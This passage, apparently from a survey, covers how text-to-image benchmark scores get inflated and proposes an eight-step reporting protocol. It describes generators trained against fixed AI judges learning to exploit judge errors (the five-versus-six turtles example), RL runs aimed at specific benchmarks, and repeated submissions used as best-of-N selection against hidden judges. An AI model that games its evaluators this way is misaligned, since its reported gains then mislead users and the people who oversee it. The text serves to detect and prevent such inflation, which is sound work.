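But a good part of the difficulty of *GenOlympiad*'s prompts seems to lie in working out what the picture should show, which a language model can do before the generator starts. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, well above Nano Banana Pro's. PromptEnhancer's 32-billion-parameter rewriter made almost no difference.

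Harder benchmarks also become training targets. *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026) describes separate reinforcement-learning runs for GenEval, a harder successor, GenEval++, and TIIF. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B provides the rewards for GenEval++ and TIIF, and TIIF supplies an official set of training prompts.

A benchmark can also have a model write its prompts during the test, as MT2IE does, so there is no fixed list to memorize. But developers can use the same idea for training. *APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one program tests the generator on 120 prompts, and GPT-5.4 reads the failures and writes new training prompts aimed at them. The prompts change every round, but the loop always uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, both to find weaknesses and to assign rewards. If GPT-4.1-mini tends to accept five turtles as six, new prompts about turtles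 will only give the generator more chances to learn that drawing five is enough.

Keeping prompts secret helps little when the template is public. Hindsight Twins did as well with new prompts as with the official ones, so hiding the official list wouldn't have lowered its score. A secret judge gives better protection if developers can't query it too often. A team that submits 50 versions of its generator and publishes the best result has used the hidden judge for best-of-N selection.

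Arenas such as GenArena compare images in pairs, so they have no maximum score and can still distinguish two excellent generators. But as with Pref-GRPO's win rates, comparing in pairs doesn't remove a judge's fixed preferences.

Flat drawings and empty scenes can score well on faithfulness, so some evaluations also measure image quality. *DynEval* assesses the two together. *LLaDA-Image* reports separate scores for quality, aesthetics, alignment, real-world fidelity and creative generation. It does not treat GenEval or DPG-Bench as primary evidence, because scores on them are near the ceiling and their rankings can differ from people's.

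### A reporting protocol

No study here ran every check that a claim of better prompt-following needs, but between them they supply most of the parts. A developer who reports such a gain could do the following:

1. Name every judge, prompt template and word list used in training, selection or prompt rewriting, and say whether the benchmark's own judge is among them. Fix the stopping point in advance. *UniEvo-VL*, for instance, reports one of its GenEval 2 results at update 200, although the score peaked at update 220.
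2. Give the score for one picture per prompt, drawn from the original wording, before any score that involves rewriting, selection or editing. List the number of pictures and edits for each, and always grade against the original prompt.
3. Score the same pictures, before and after training, with a second judge from another model family that had no role in training. Compare the two gains, not the two levels.
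4. Include a benchmark with a different vocabulary and full scene descriptions, so that practice on one template can't account for the whole result.
5. Ask a fixed set of questions about things the prompts don't mention, such as plain backgrounds, sunset light, a vintage look, centered objects and stray text. Measure quality and the variety of pictures from the same prompt as well.
6. Train at least three times, draw four pictures per prompt and report the spread. Hindsight Twins' runs on the official prompts had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.
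7. Have people tick off the atoms in pictures from before and after training, without knowing which is which, and choose the better picture of each pair. With 400 pictures per version, a success rate near 35% has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 2,000 it is about 2.
8. Publish the pictures with the date and version of each judge, as UniGenBench does with the pictures on its leaderboard, so that others can score them again when a better judge appears. Repeat the human check whenever the benchmark takes in a new generation of generators.
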